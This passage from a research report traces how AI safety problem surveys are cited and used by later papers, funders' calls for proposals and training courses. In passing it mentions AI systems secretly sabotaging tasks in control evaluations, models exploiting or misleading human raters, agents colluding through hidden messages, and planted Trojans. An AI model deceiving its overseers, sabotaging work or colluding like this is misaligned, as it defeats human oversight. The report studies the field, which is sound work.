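| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, 2024 | 2016 list | Three problem definitions compared with real failures | 4 |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues | The Swiss cheese comparison | 1 |
| Juric and colleagues, 2020 | 2016 list | One in a table of general surveys | 1 |
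| Juric and colleagues, 2020 | 2016 list | The need to avoid catastrophic mistakes during training | 3 |

These works are all about the field or some part of it, and none is an ordinary experimental paper drawn at random from the papers that cite a survey. Uptake should mostly appear in experimental papers. The table illustrates the coding, but its proportions don't show how often papers in general reach each step.

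Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite both surveys when they say that part of the literature consists of reviews. The 2016 list is one of three reviews they cite on "well-established areas", and the 2021 survey is one of three on "emerging or hypothetical issues". Both are ritual citations, because other reviews could take their place. The label "emerging or hypothetical" also doesn't fit the 2021 survey well, since the survey includes adversarial robustness, which many researchers were already working on.

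The same paper's use of both lists as starting points for snowball sampling is harder to place on the five-step scale. The passage names no problem or category, which makes it a step 1. But unlike ritual citations, these references aren't interchangeable, because different starting papers would have led to a different set of candidates. The scale has no step for a survey used as a search tool.

Roytburg and Miller write that the 2016 paper "defined a technical research agenda around five problems", and then list all five. This citation is step 2, because it helps describe the whole field and doesn't single out any problem. A stricter reader might call it step 3, because their next paragraph ties individual problems to older ideas, for instance scalable oversight to the question of how people could supervise a superintelligence. Either way, it falls short of uptake, because their paper doesn't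 study any of the five problems.

In their next sentence, they make the stronger claim that work on alignment, control and interpretability emerged from this agenda. A reader who codes passages should keep such a claim separate from the citation, because it is about history and the 2016 list can't be evidence for it. Interpretability also isn't one of the list's five problems.

The step 3 passage comes from Juric and colleagues, who cite the 2016 list to support their claim that preventing catastrophic mistakes during training is a "non-negotiable need" when a system acts in the real world. The reference is problem-specific, since it concerns only safe exploration. It is also easy to replace, because their own table of surveys includes one entirely about safe exploration that would probably have supported the sentence just as well.

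Some influence may also go uncited. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention research on "systemic safety", which is also the name of one of the four areas in the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include the survey in their bibliography, but at this point they cite a different paper by Hendrycks and co-authors, on teaching AI systems shared human values, and a paper on how to argue that a machine-learning component is safe. They may have taken the term from the survey without crediting it, cited the wrong Hendrycks paper, or found the term elsewhere. A search for formal references to the survey would miss this passage.

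Readers of a survey don't always know why it was written, either. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explain that the 2021 survey was written for academics, many of whom wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post then covers many of the same areas, and a few more, in terms of existential risk. An academic who cites the survey for adversarial robustness may therefore have no interest in the concern about existential risk behind it. Because the post and the survey share an author, the post is little evidence of how outsiders use the list.

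### Narrow surveys and numbered questions

A survey of a single technique probably draws more citations about specific problems than a broad survey does. People who cite Casper and colleagues are likely to be writing about RLHF, and many will be trying to fix part of it, whereas people who cite Anwar and colleagues may be writing about almost any aspect of LLMs. Casper and colleagues' list of challenges is also short enough to remember.

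But citations of a narrow survey can be ritual too. "RLHF has known limitations" is more precise than "AI safety is unsolved", and it still names none of the 23 challenges. A careless reader could give such a passage step 3 merely because the survey's title is specific. We can't settle the question from the table, because none of its passages cites the RLHF or the interpretability survey.

A fair test would compare one narrow and one broad survey from the same year, using a random sample of the papers that cite each and excluding papers that share an author with the survey. If 30% of the citing passages were problem-specific for one survey and 15% for the other, the test would need about 120 passages per survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

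The coding would be much easier if papers cited problems by number. If a paper cited question 25 in the survey by Reuel and colleagues, nobody would have to guess which problem its authors meant. None of the passages in the table refers to a problem by number, but none of them cites that survey either.

Authors may have a good reason to avoid citing questions by number. A question's number can change when a new version of a preprint adds or merges questions. Anwar and colleagues posted a second version five months after the first, and the file had more than doubled in size. A citation by number would have to include the version. Quoting a few words of the question is safer and lets readers see at once whether the paper addresses the question as worded in the survey.

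### Raji and Dobbe's case against the 2016 definitions

The table's only step 4 entry is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which two critics, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, wrote at the AI Now Institute in New York. It appeared as a preprint in 2024, although its newest references are from 2020. They chose the 2016 list because people so often cite it as a taxonomy of AI safety. For each of three problems on the list, they found real cases that seemed to fit the definition and asked what had gone wrong.

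For safe exploration, they used two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. This resembles a known technical problem in which a system behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards and rarely did. The board attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture".

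The other crash happened in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, after the system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The car had what safety researchers call *safe interruptibility*, because the driver could have taken control at any moment, but he didn't. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as one of the main causes and criticised how the car checked whether its driver was paying attention. According to Raji and Dobbe, both cars had a working safeguard, but the people who were supposed to use it didn't.

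Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats side effects as something the designer didn't want. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes accept harm to others because the system benefits the company. They add harms that occur before a system does anything, such as badly paid annotation work, the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition, and the energy used in training.

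The third problem is scalable oversight. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law barred access to patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same because four cases were too few to change them. The programme ended before any doctor had relied on the tool to treat a patient.

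Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research focuses too much on what the developer controls, such as reward functions and training conditions. They want researchers to study mistakes in ordinary engineering work, test problem definitions against real cases, and give people affected by a system a say in what counts as safe.

One defence of the list is that it covers only accidents. The abstract of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines these as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from "poor design of real-world AI systems". A company that knowingly trades privacy for accuracy hasn't had an accident in this sense. Bad pay for annotators is serious, but a list of accident problems can reasonably leave it out.

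This reply works for Netflix but much less well for the cars. Nobody at Uber or Tesla intended the crashes, and a system that lets its human supervisor stop paying attention is poorly designed by most standards. People who cite the list also tend to leave out its limited scope. Roytburg and Miller, for example, present the five problems as the technical agenda of AI safety as a whole. Part of the critique may therefore apply more to how people use the list than to its original claims.

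Some of the poor fit between definition and case may also come from pairing the case with the wrong definition. Safe exploration concerns the harm a system does by trying things out in order to learn, but the Tesla belonged to a customer and was using a feature already on sale. Its technical failure was that it didn't recognise an unusual-looking truck, which sounds more like a failure of robustness to distributional change. That problem is on the 2016 list but isn't one of the three Raji and Dobbe examined. Watson's trouble with a new drug also fits under it.

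Raji and Dobbe's main point would still hold if the crash were relabelled. The NTSB's explanation centred on how people and safeguards worked together, and none of the five headings would lead a researcher to examine that. Raji and Dobbe describe the paper as an initial investigation, and its four cases, chosen to fit the definitions, can't show how often this happens. The cases do show that it happens in accidents serious enough for a federal inquiry.

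Later surveys cover more of this ground. Hendrycks and colleagues include systemic safety, and Anwar and colleagues devote one of their three groups of challenges to sociotechnical problems, which arise from the way people and institutions use a system. The critique may not have prompted this wider scope, since many others were making similar arguments. Dobbe, now at Delft University of Technology, has since responded to the government-backed International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The paper takes the standpoint of system safety, an engineering tradition that treats accidents as failures of whole organisations and their technology together.

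## Do funders take their calls for proposals from the surveys?

Funders mostly do not take their calls for proposals from the surveys. Of five calls from 2023 to 2026, only one names a problem survey as an inspiration for its research agenda, and one of that call's funders had published the survey. The other four cite the surveys briefly or not at all, though the wording of one suggests that whoever drafted it had read at least a survey's abstract.

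A call usually contains a rationale, a list of research topics, some exclusions and the criteria for choosing projects. A survey cited only in the rationale may have influenced the funder as little as a ritual citation influences a paper. If the survey's problems also appear among the topics, that is stronger evidence that the funder used the survey. But a funder reaches step 4 of the five-step scale only by paying for work on a listed problem, so a call without awards can't get past step 3.

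### A survey from one of the funders

In June 2026, five organisations invited proposals on the safety of large populations of AI agents with different owners. They were the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the total funding as up to $10 million. A single project can get up to $1 million.

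According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the call "has been inspired by three recent papers". One, from Google DeepMind, is about highly capable AI emerging from networks of less capable systems. In another, ARIA argues for building ways for agents to make secure contracts with each other. The third is the survey by Hammond and colleagues, which the Foundation had published as its first technical report. Each paper came from a different one of the call's five funders.

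The funders also credit the survey with the point that interacting agents can fail in new ways, including collusion, conflict, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and new security holes. These are five of the survey's ten main headings. The introduction cites the survey in one other place, for the remark that making individual models safe isn't enough, which several older papers could also have supported.

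The research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* has four parts, on test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure (such as identity systems for agents) and oversight. The last three parts contain 13 lettered research directions, none of which cites the survey, so readers can trace the survey's problems into the agenda only by comparing the contents of the two documents.

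| Heading in the survey | Closest topic in the call | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Choosing what to reveal to which agents, so that they coordinate better | Brief mention |
| Conflict | Agents' tendency to cooperate or defect; threats from malicious delegates | Partial |
| Collusion | Detecting unwanted coordination, including hidden messages | Close |
| Information asymmetries | Ways for an agent to prove something about itself without revealing sensitive details | Close |
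| Network effects | Attacks and failures that spread from agent to agent | Close |
| Selection pressures | How training data and objectives affect cooperation | Partial |
| Destabilising dynamics | Sudden changes in a population; circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents act | Close |
| Commitment and trust | Reputation systems, credible commitments and dispute resolution | Close |
| Emergent agency | Definitions and tests of goals or abilities that only the group has | Close |
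| Multi-agent security | Testing whether a network withstands a hostile minority of agents | Close |

Seven of the survey's ten headings have a close counterpart in the call and two have a partial one, while the tenth, miscoordination, gets only a brief mention. The call also resembles the survey in its methods. Hammond and colleagues recommend open-ended simulations and studies of how well simulations match real deployments. The first part of the call is entirely about realistic test environments, and applicants must explain when conclusions from a simulation hold outside it.

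But we can't tell from the table which of the three papers a topic came from. Credible commitments between agents, for example, are in the survey but are also close to the subject of ARIA's paper. Group-level abilities are in both the survey and the Google DeepMind paper. Collusion and destabilising dynamics are the safest topics to attribute to the survey, because the funders mention them only when describing it.

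The funders also left out some of the survey's topics. The call doesn't mention military uses of AI, one of the survey's examples of conflict. The survey's ethical implications include "agentic inequality", the gap between people who can deploy powerful agents and people who can't, which Schmidt Sciences puts out of scope as "a distinct agenda". Legal liability for harm from multi-agent systems is on the survey's governance list, but the call excludes purely policy-oriented work. It also excludes studies of simple games unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, which rules out some of what the survey suggests under evolutionary game theory.

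This is still the clearest use of a survey in the five calls. It stays at step 3 until the funders choose projects. They set an early August deadline and promised decisions in the autumn, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had listed no awards by 9 September 2026.

The author overlap is also the largest. Lewis Hammond, the survey's lead author, signed the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) as the Foundation's research director. Ten of the survey's 44 authors gave an affiliation with one of the funders, three with the Foundation and seven with Google DeepMind. The call is therefore poor evidence that the survey persuaded anyone who wasn't already interested. Nobody hid the overlap, and it is reasonable for a charity to publish a list of neglected problems and then raise money for them.

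Schmidt Sciences might be a better example of an outsider persuaded by the survey. However, according to its draft agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), it was already planning to fund work on "agent and multi-agent AI" in September 2024, five months before the survey came out. The survey may still have influenced what Schmidt Sciences wanted to know about interacting agents.

### Half a sentence for one survey, a subsection for another

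Schmidt Sciences also has a broader call of its own. The call's research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), cites two of the six surveys and treats them very differently.

Schmidt Sciences cites the survey of RLHF by Casper and colleagues once, in a passage on why current alignment methods are insufficient. It writes that these methods often change only a model's surface behaviour and fail in new situations, citing a different paper for both claims. It then adds "among other known limitations" and cites Casper and colleagues. This citation is perfunctory, since the passage mentions none of the survey's 23 challenges and any critical review of RLHF would have served as well.

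The agenda does cover some of the same problems. For example, Schmidt Sciences asks how human biases affect the supervision of very capable models and whether AI judges have similar biases. Casper and colleagues list rater error among their challenges, but for an overview of supervision the agenda directs readers to section 6.1 of a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and co-authors at Google DeepMind. The multi-agent call refers applicants to the same section. The section number suggests that the funder expects people to look up the passage, which it doesn't seem to expect for its reference to Casper and colleagues.

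The agenda cites Hammond and colleagues three times, always alongside at least one other paper. All three citations support general statements, such as the claim that a group of agents can pose risks even when each member seems aligned. On their own, they would be step 1, or step 2 if multi-agent risk counts as a category that the survey helped to define. The third citation opens a subsection with six groups of questions on multi-agent risks, which makes the survey look more important to the agenda than the RLHF survey, but the subsection cites three other works alongside it.

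The wording gives stronger evidence. In its question on collusion, Schmidt Sciences asks when agents combine to "develop dangerous capabilities that cannot be ascribed to any individual". In the introduction to their survey, Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents could "develop dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The question doesn't cite the survey, but the two papers it does cite are among the five that the survey cites for that sentence.

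Somebody probably adapted that sentence from the survey, though one of the survey's authors may have contributed it, since experts from academia, industry and nonprofits informed the agenda. Either way, a reader who checked only formal citations would miss the closest connection between the two documents.

The call excludes projects purely on interpretability, as well as policy and AI governance, so it is unlikely to draw much on the interpretability survey by Sharkey and colleagues or the governance survey by Reuel and colleagues. Schmidt Sciences, which commissioned the interpretability survey, has a separate pilot programme for interpretability, where that survey's problems would fit more naturally.

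Watermarking to authenticate content is also out of scope, but in the multi-agent call Schmidt Sciences invites work on watermarks that show which agent produced an output. A search for the word "watermarking" would therefore find it in both calls.

### Funders who write their own lists

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas, with a star on the seven that the funder most wanted to support and a dagger on the three for which it set a high bar.

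The guide refers to many papers and blog posts, most of them single studies. None of those it identifies by author is one of the six surveys or the 2016 list that preceded them, though some links are only the word "here", and one of those could lead to a survey. Two of the surveys came out in January and February 2025, probably too late for the guide to use, but the other four had been available for at least half a year.

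The guide does cover the surveys' problems. One of its areas is "reward hacking of human oversight", where a model learns to exploit the mistakes of the people who rate it. Casper and colleagues described the same danger in 2023. Open Philanthropy instead cites an experiment in which raters overlooked serious errors in a model's writing, and two later studies with early evidence that training can teach models to exploit such blind spots. For a literature review, it recommends a blog post by the researcher Lilian Weng.

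The guide also divides the topic differently. To qualify, a project in this area must address errors by the human raters. Showing that a model can fool a learned reward model isn't enough, although faults in reward models are a large part of what Casper and colleagues cover.

The surveys' questions may be too big for a call for proposals. Anwar and colleagues wanted each of their questions to be about the size of a dissertation, whereas Open Philanthropy often suggests a follow-up experiment, such as repeating one of the studies on raters with larger models or more realistic feedback. A list of recent studies is more useful for planning such an experiment than a list of open problems, because applicants need to know exactly what the last team did.

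Survey authors still had some influence on the guide, through their experiments rather than their surveys. The guide cites work led by Akbir Khan, Alexander Meinke and Sumeet Motwani, who are three of the multi-agent survey's 44 authors. If one of the guide's topics matches that survey, the funder may have got it from their earlier papers.

A funder's close ties with research groups also influence its choice of topics. Another starred area is the "control evaluation", in which one team instructs AI systems to sabotage a task in secret, while the other tries to get useful work out of those systems or at least catch them. The guide tells applicants to read a paper on the method by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who developed it at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the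 AI IPOs*). The funder therefore supports the group that its topic came from, but this overlap has nothing to do with the surveys.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, went further and tried to add to the existing lists. It leads The Alignment Project, an international research fund that began in 2025. In the launch post, the organisers said they hoped their list of research ideas would be "a novel contribution to the alignment field" and that they had deliberately chosen areas that safety researchers underrate. A well-known survey is unlikely to be a good source of such areas, since anything on it has already had some publicity.

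UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites applicants to look at "others' lists and overviews" and gives three examples, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Each comes from a single organisation, so they are closer to laboratory agendas than to problem surveys. The institute doesn't explain its choice, but it may have picked groups that its staff know well.

The list is also unusual in grouping questions by academic discipline. The institute hopes to attract people from many fields, and it tells readers to go straight to the questions for their own field.

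Many of the list's alignment questions are about scalable oversight, particularly debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. The organisers of The Alignment Project say this is because their own teams and collaborators had already worked on scalable oversight. Few funders explain so openly why one part of a list is longer than another. Without that explanation, the overlap in topics might have suggested that the institute had taken scalable oversight from one of the surveys.

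### The NSF's opening sentence

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) posted the call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in February 2023. It offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems with machine-learning components, in areas such as healthcare and finance. The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners.

The NSF cites no research papers in the document, only laws, application rules and its own strategic plan. The absence of the surveys therefore means much less than it does in Open Philanthropy's guide, which cites hundreds of other works.

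The opening of the NSF call closely resembles the abstract of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues. In the call's first sentence, the NSF writes that AI systems "rapidly increase in size", "acquire new capabilities" and are "deployed in high-stakes ...", which makes their safety extremely important. The survey's abstract begins by describing machine-learning systems as "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and "increasingly deployed in high-stakes settings", and then calls safety a leading research priority.

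In the next sentence, the NSF asks for systems that are robust to extreme events, and for people to monitor them for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. These requests match the first two of the survey's four areas, robustness and monitoring, and the survey's idea of robustness includes rare events. Later the NSF mentions tail risks, meaning unlikely but severe outcomes, and methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues also want researchers to discover unexpected capabilities early.

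Most of these terms would be weak evidence by themselves. "Tail risk" is a common expression in finance, and engineers were monitoring machines for anomalies long before anyone wrote about AI safety. Two groups of computer scientists who worried about unreliable systems in 2021 and 2023 would probably use some of the same words.

The opening sentence is much harder to explain that way. Many papers from those years begin with the growth of AI models, but this sentence makes the same three observations in the same order, in almost the same phrases, and draws the same conclusion. Most likely, someone involved in the drafting had read the survey's abstract or another text that borrowed from it. That would be uncited influence, though possibly shallow, since a person can borrow an opening line without reading further.

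The rest of the call follows the survey less closely. It excludes research on defending systems against adversaries, although adversarial robustness is one of the survey's twelve problems. The exclusion may still be consistent with the survey, because Hendrycks and colleagues gave that problem their lowest score for neglectedness, and a funder who trusted the scores might well leave it to others. But the NSF could also have excluded security research for ordinary administrative reasons.

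The requirements for applicants draw more on the engineering tradition of verifying that a system meets a specification than on the survey, and a team could meet them all without having heard of the survey. Applicants had to define safety for their system in plain English, state the conditions under which it would hold, and propose a way to establish how far the system was safe in that sense. They then had to test all of this, and larger projects had to do so on an actual system.

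None of the four programme directors the NSF lists as contacts wrote the survey, but that doesn't show who drafted the call or advised on it. The two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were under strict rules about the choice of projects. Their employees couldn't take part in proposals, and the two organisations could only observe the review while the NSF made the decisions. These rules wouldn't have prevented either partner from suggesting an opening sentence for the call.

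### What the money went to

Even a call that copied every question from a survey might not lead to work on those questions, because funders usually let applicants propose something else. Schmidt Sciences welcomes proposals outside the listed topics in both of its 2026 calls if they serve the same goals, and UK AISI makes a similar offer. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the first selection criterion in the multi-agent call is whether a proposal engages with "the intention behind" the agenda's questions, which gives reviewers considerable freedom. Awards are therefore better evidence of uptake than calls.

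The NSF made its first awards in 2023, when it gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Counting how many of them fit the headings of the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues would tell us almost nothing about the survey's influence. The NSF rejected any proposal that didn't deal with safety characteristics such as robustness, tail risks or uncertainty, so nearly every funded project would fit the survey's headings on robustness or monitoring, whether or not the applicants or the NSF had taken anything from it.

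A better check is to look at the papers that come out of the grants. The awards are easy to find because proposal titles had to begin with "SLES:", and researchers must acknowledge the NSF and its partners when they publish work from these grants. Someone could collect those papers, see which cite the survey, and place the citing passages on the five-step scale. If a team wrote that it had chosen its problem from the survey, that would be uptake in an NSF-funded research paper, but it wouldn't show that the NSF had chosen the project because of the survey.

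The Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund had grown to more than £27 million by then, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60, but the true average may be lower because the department expected a second round that summer.

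Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* names economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields that the projects would cover. This matches the institute's own list, which is arranged by discipline, much better than it matches any of the surveys. But knowing a project's field doesn't identify the problem it addresses, since a cryptographer with a grant might be working on something from the institute's agenda, on a question that also appears in the governance survey by Reuel and colleagues, or on an idea of their own.

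Sorting the 60 projects by topic would raise a different problem from the one with the NSF. Anwar and colleagues ask so many questions about language models that an alignment project would probably match at least one of them, even if nobody involved had read the survey. It would be more informative to look for a project on an unusual problem that only one survey lists, and then check whether the application or the published work credits that survey.

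### The same names on several calls

The same organisations are behind several of the five calls, so the calls aren't independent tests of whether funders use surveys. Schmidt Sciences issued one, co-funded the multi-agent call and backs The Alignment Project. ARIA also supports the multi-agent call and The Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy wrote the 2025 guide and was a partner in the NSF's programme. Its guide recommends Schmidt Sciences' SAFE-AI call to applicants who want to estimate how often a model will misbehave in very rare cases.

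If a few people at Schmidt Sciences think highly of a survey, it could therefore appear in several calls. This may have happened with the survey by Hammond and colleagues, which both of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agendas cite along with the same Google DeepMind paper on networks of AI systems. The two citations may reflect the reading of one small team rather than two independent endorsements.

AI companies also help fund this research. Anthropic backs The Alignment Project and wrote one of the three lists that UK AISI recommends. Google DeepMind wrote another of the three, helped pay for the multi-agent call, and wrote one of the papers that inspired it. OpenAI gave The Alignment Project £5.6 million but said, according to Business Today, that its money wouldn't influence how the fund selects projects. Companies can still affect what applicants propose, though, if the funder has told applicants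 to look at the companies' lists for ideas.

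## What do courses and training programmes take from the surveys?

Courses mostly use the surveys as reading, which is often optional. A teacher can also plan a whole course around a survey's categories or send students to it for project ideas. On the five-step scale, these uses range from a general mention to step 4, a session or exercise on a listed problem. A syllabus can't show whether students did the reading or where they got their project ideas.

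### A survey author's own course

*Introduction to ML Safety*, a course from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is organised in nearly the same way as the 2021 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues. The course is for people who already know deep learning.

| Area in the survey | Unit in the course | Topics in the unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Safety engineering | Breaking down risks, systems view of safety, extreme events |
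| Robustness | Robustness | Adversaries, rare events |
| Monitoring | Monitoring | Anomalies, uncertainty, transparency, hidden triggers planted in a model ("Trojans"), unexpected behaviour |
| Alignment | Control | Honesty, learning human values, machine ethics, goals of a system's parts |
| Systemic safety | Systemic safety | AI for better reasoning, AI for cyberdefence, cooperative AI |
| None | Further existential risks | Future scenarios, selection pressures, how to avoid making AI more capable as a side effect of safety work |

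The change from "alignment" to "control" is only in the wording. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* reproduces the course's first slide, which uses the term "alignment" and defines it much as the survey does.

The course description also opens with almost the same sentence as the survey's abstract, as does the NSF's 2023 call for proposals. Whoever drafted the call may have taken the sentence from the course page rather than the survey, if the page already had it.

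Students read about the listed problems and also complete assignments on them. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the robustness section has one written and one programming assignment on methods in adversarial robustness, one of the survey's twelve problems. The monitoring section has two programming assignments, on detecting anomalies and Trojans. This puts the course at step 4, although students practise existing methods and don't have to answer an open question.

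However, the course is almost no evidence of the survey's influence on other people, because Hendrycks, the survey's lead author, directs the Center and designed and teaches the course, as *Skill up in ML for AI safety* explains. The survey also may not be the course's main source. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, most of the course's areas also appear in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the later post in which Hendrycks and a co-author discussed existential risk more openly. The course's final unit is closer to that post than to the survey.

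### How BlueDot replaced the RLHF survey

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses for people entering the field and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so a required reading in one of its courses can reach many newcomers.

Its alignment course grew out of a curriculum by Richard Ngo. The 2022 version had eight weeks of readings and then a project. The survey by Hendrycks and colleagues was optional further reading in week 3, which covered how misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe and what could prevent it. Ngo estimated it would take 50 minutes to read and recommended it for its links to mainstream machine learning. The required overview was a 35-minute piece by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

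The RLHF survey by Casper and colleagues has a more prominent place in BlueDot Impact's later AI Alignment course, where it is one of four main readings on RLHF in *Unit 3*. Another thirteen readings are optional. The four main readings should take 2 hours 20 minutes altogether, or 35 minutes each on average. That isn't long for a paper that covers 23 challenges, so many students probably skimmed it.

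BlueDot's staff weren't happy with it as a course text. In BlueDot Impact's *AI safety articles we would like to exist*, they call it a good general paper but "quite long and somewhat unprioritised". They had combined it with exercises and other material, and people still often finished the course slightly confused about why RLHF doesn't make AI safe. They wanted a short article with plenty of examples on a few dangers:

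- sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear;
- deception;
- jailbreaks;
- the ease with which someone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

Casper and colleagues separate fundamental problems from tractable ones, but their survey is still unprioritised for a beginner because it doesn't show which problems to learn about first. For a student with half an hour, that order matters more than whether a problem is tractable.

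The same post gives a rare estimate of what students learn from a reading. About half of the people who read *Zoom In*, a well-known article on interpretability, seemed to confuse two of its basic concepts, features and circuits. BlueDot gave no similar estimate for the RLHF survey. We would learn more about the survey's use in teaching from such an estimate than from its place on the reading list.

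BlueDot Impact later published its own article, *RLHF limitations for AI safety*, which explains seven weaknesses. Some are also in the survey by Casper and colleagues, such as careless or biased raters and outputs too complicated for people to judge. The article doesn't mention the survey, but it includes the robot-hand experiment that the survey recounts.

BlueDot could easily have known the robot hand example without the survey, which is a simpler explanation than uncited influence. The example comes from work that Christiano and co-authors published in 2017, and Ngo's notes from 2022 already mention that work as a case of an agent misleading its human evaluator. The survey didn't appear until July 2023.

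In its current course, BlueDot Impact has replaced the survey with a shorter, easier article on the problems of RLHF, rather than with newer research. The survey isn't among the three main readings in the RLHF part of *Unit 2*, which take 35 minutes in total, or the two optional ones.

The interpretability readings changed differently. BlueDot Impact's older *Unit 6* assigned introductions to the subject and two posts on whether interpretability makes AI safer. The current course keeps some of this material, but the second half of its *Unit 4* is mostly about recent research, such as a study of how to audit a language model for hidden objectives. Neither half of the unit includes the interpretability survey by Sharkey and colleagues.

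Another part of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* assigns a Google DeepMind paper on the company's approach to safety and Anthropic's list of recommended research directions as an overview of safety techniques. Both resemble the single-organisation lists that UK AISI recommends to applicants. Students have 25 minutes for these and one other reading, so they can't read much of the Google DeepMind paper, which is over a hundred pages long.

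BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* explains that the organisation rebuilt its courses because OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 convinced staff that AI was advancing faster than the courses allowed for. Surveys had little to do with the decision. Staff interviewed more than 50 experts and arranged the new courses around five layers of defence: preventing dangerous AI, detecting it, constraining it, withstanding it and adapting to it. The survey by Hendrycks and colleagues treats alignment and robustness as separate areas, but BlueDot puts them in the same layer.

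BlueDot's comparison of layers of safety to slices of Swiss cheese is poor evidence that the course designers used a survey. Casper and colleagues make the same comparison, but it is common in accident research, and BlueDot's own examples of layered safety are nuclear reactors and aviation.

### Student groups and universities

The RLHF survey remains on some student groups' reading lists. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, lists it last among five recommended readings in *Week 2*. One of the four core readings that week is a 2024 experiment by Wen and co-authors on how RLHF can teach language models to mislead people. This is close to the survey's problem of raters who miss errors, so MAIA gives a newer study more prominence than the survey on a similar topic. Participants have no assigned work outside the weekly meetings, according to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), so probably only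 the keenest read the survey.

Another reading group's session plan, in *Alignment and RLHF*, allows 20 minutes for a paper on open problems in RLHF, which seems to be the survey by Casper and colleagues. If so, the group has less than a minute for each challenge the survey lists. Members apparently read during the meeting, so the 20 minutes may also have to include discussion.

Old reading lists can also survive when other courses copy them. TAISI, a Toronto group, describes the readings for its autumn 2025 fellowship as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum, and its third week has the same title as the BlueDot unit that contained the RLHF survey. The survey is therefore probably on the Toronto list too, and counting both syllabuses would count one teacher's decision twice.

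University courses give students more to do. Barez's syllabus, *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), describes a five-day course at Oxford, with lectures open to all students and afternoon labs for doctoral students in one programme. In the labs, students work on agents that exploit badly specified goals in small simulated worlds, on RLHF, and on a technique for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. They also write a 1,500-word report on an alignment failure of their choice.

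None of the surveys appears in that syllabus, although a student could easily choose one of the 23 RLHF challenges for the report. David Krueger, a guest tutor on the course, co-wrote the RLHF survey with Casper and colleagues. Students might have heard about the survey from him, which the syllabus would not show.

The format of a course can also favour other kinds of reading. The head teaching assistant for Barak's (2025) AI safety course at Harvard describes it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* as a research seminar in which students learned to replicate important papers. A problem survey is little help with that, because it has no experiment to repeat. Before the course began, a reader replied to *Call for suggestions* with several recent studies and forecasts, and a list of open problems in one new topic, emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow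 kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

Students can also learn a survey's ideas from textbooks. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, suggests two readings, including a textbook by Hendrycks. Students could learn some of the survey's categories from the book without seeing the survey. A count of syllabuses that include the survey would miss these students, and so would a search for citations in their final projects, on which the course is graded.

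### Where student projects come from

The surveys have more competition as a source of projects. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, includes the interpretability survey by Sharkey and colleagues among the project ideas in its *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*. The same section links to a list of more than 100 projects and open problems in AI evaluation, and to a list of more than 45 interpretability projects from Apollo Research. Apollo also wrote the synthesis for the interpretability survey, so newcomers can choose between two lists from the same organisation, one of which consists of projects. The June 2025 edition, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), has 67 resources, so inclusion is a fairly weak recommendation.

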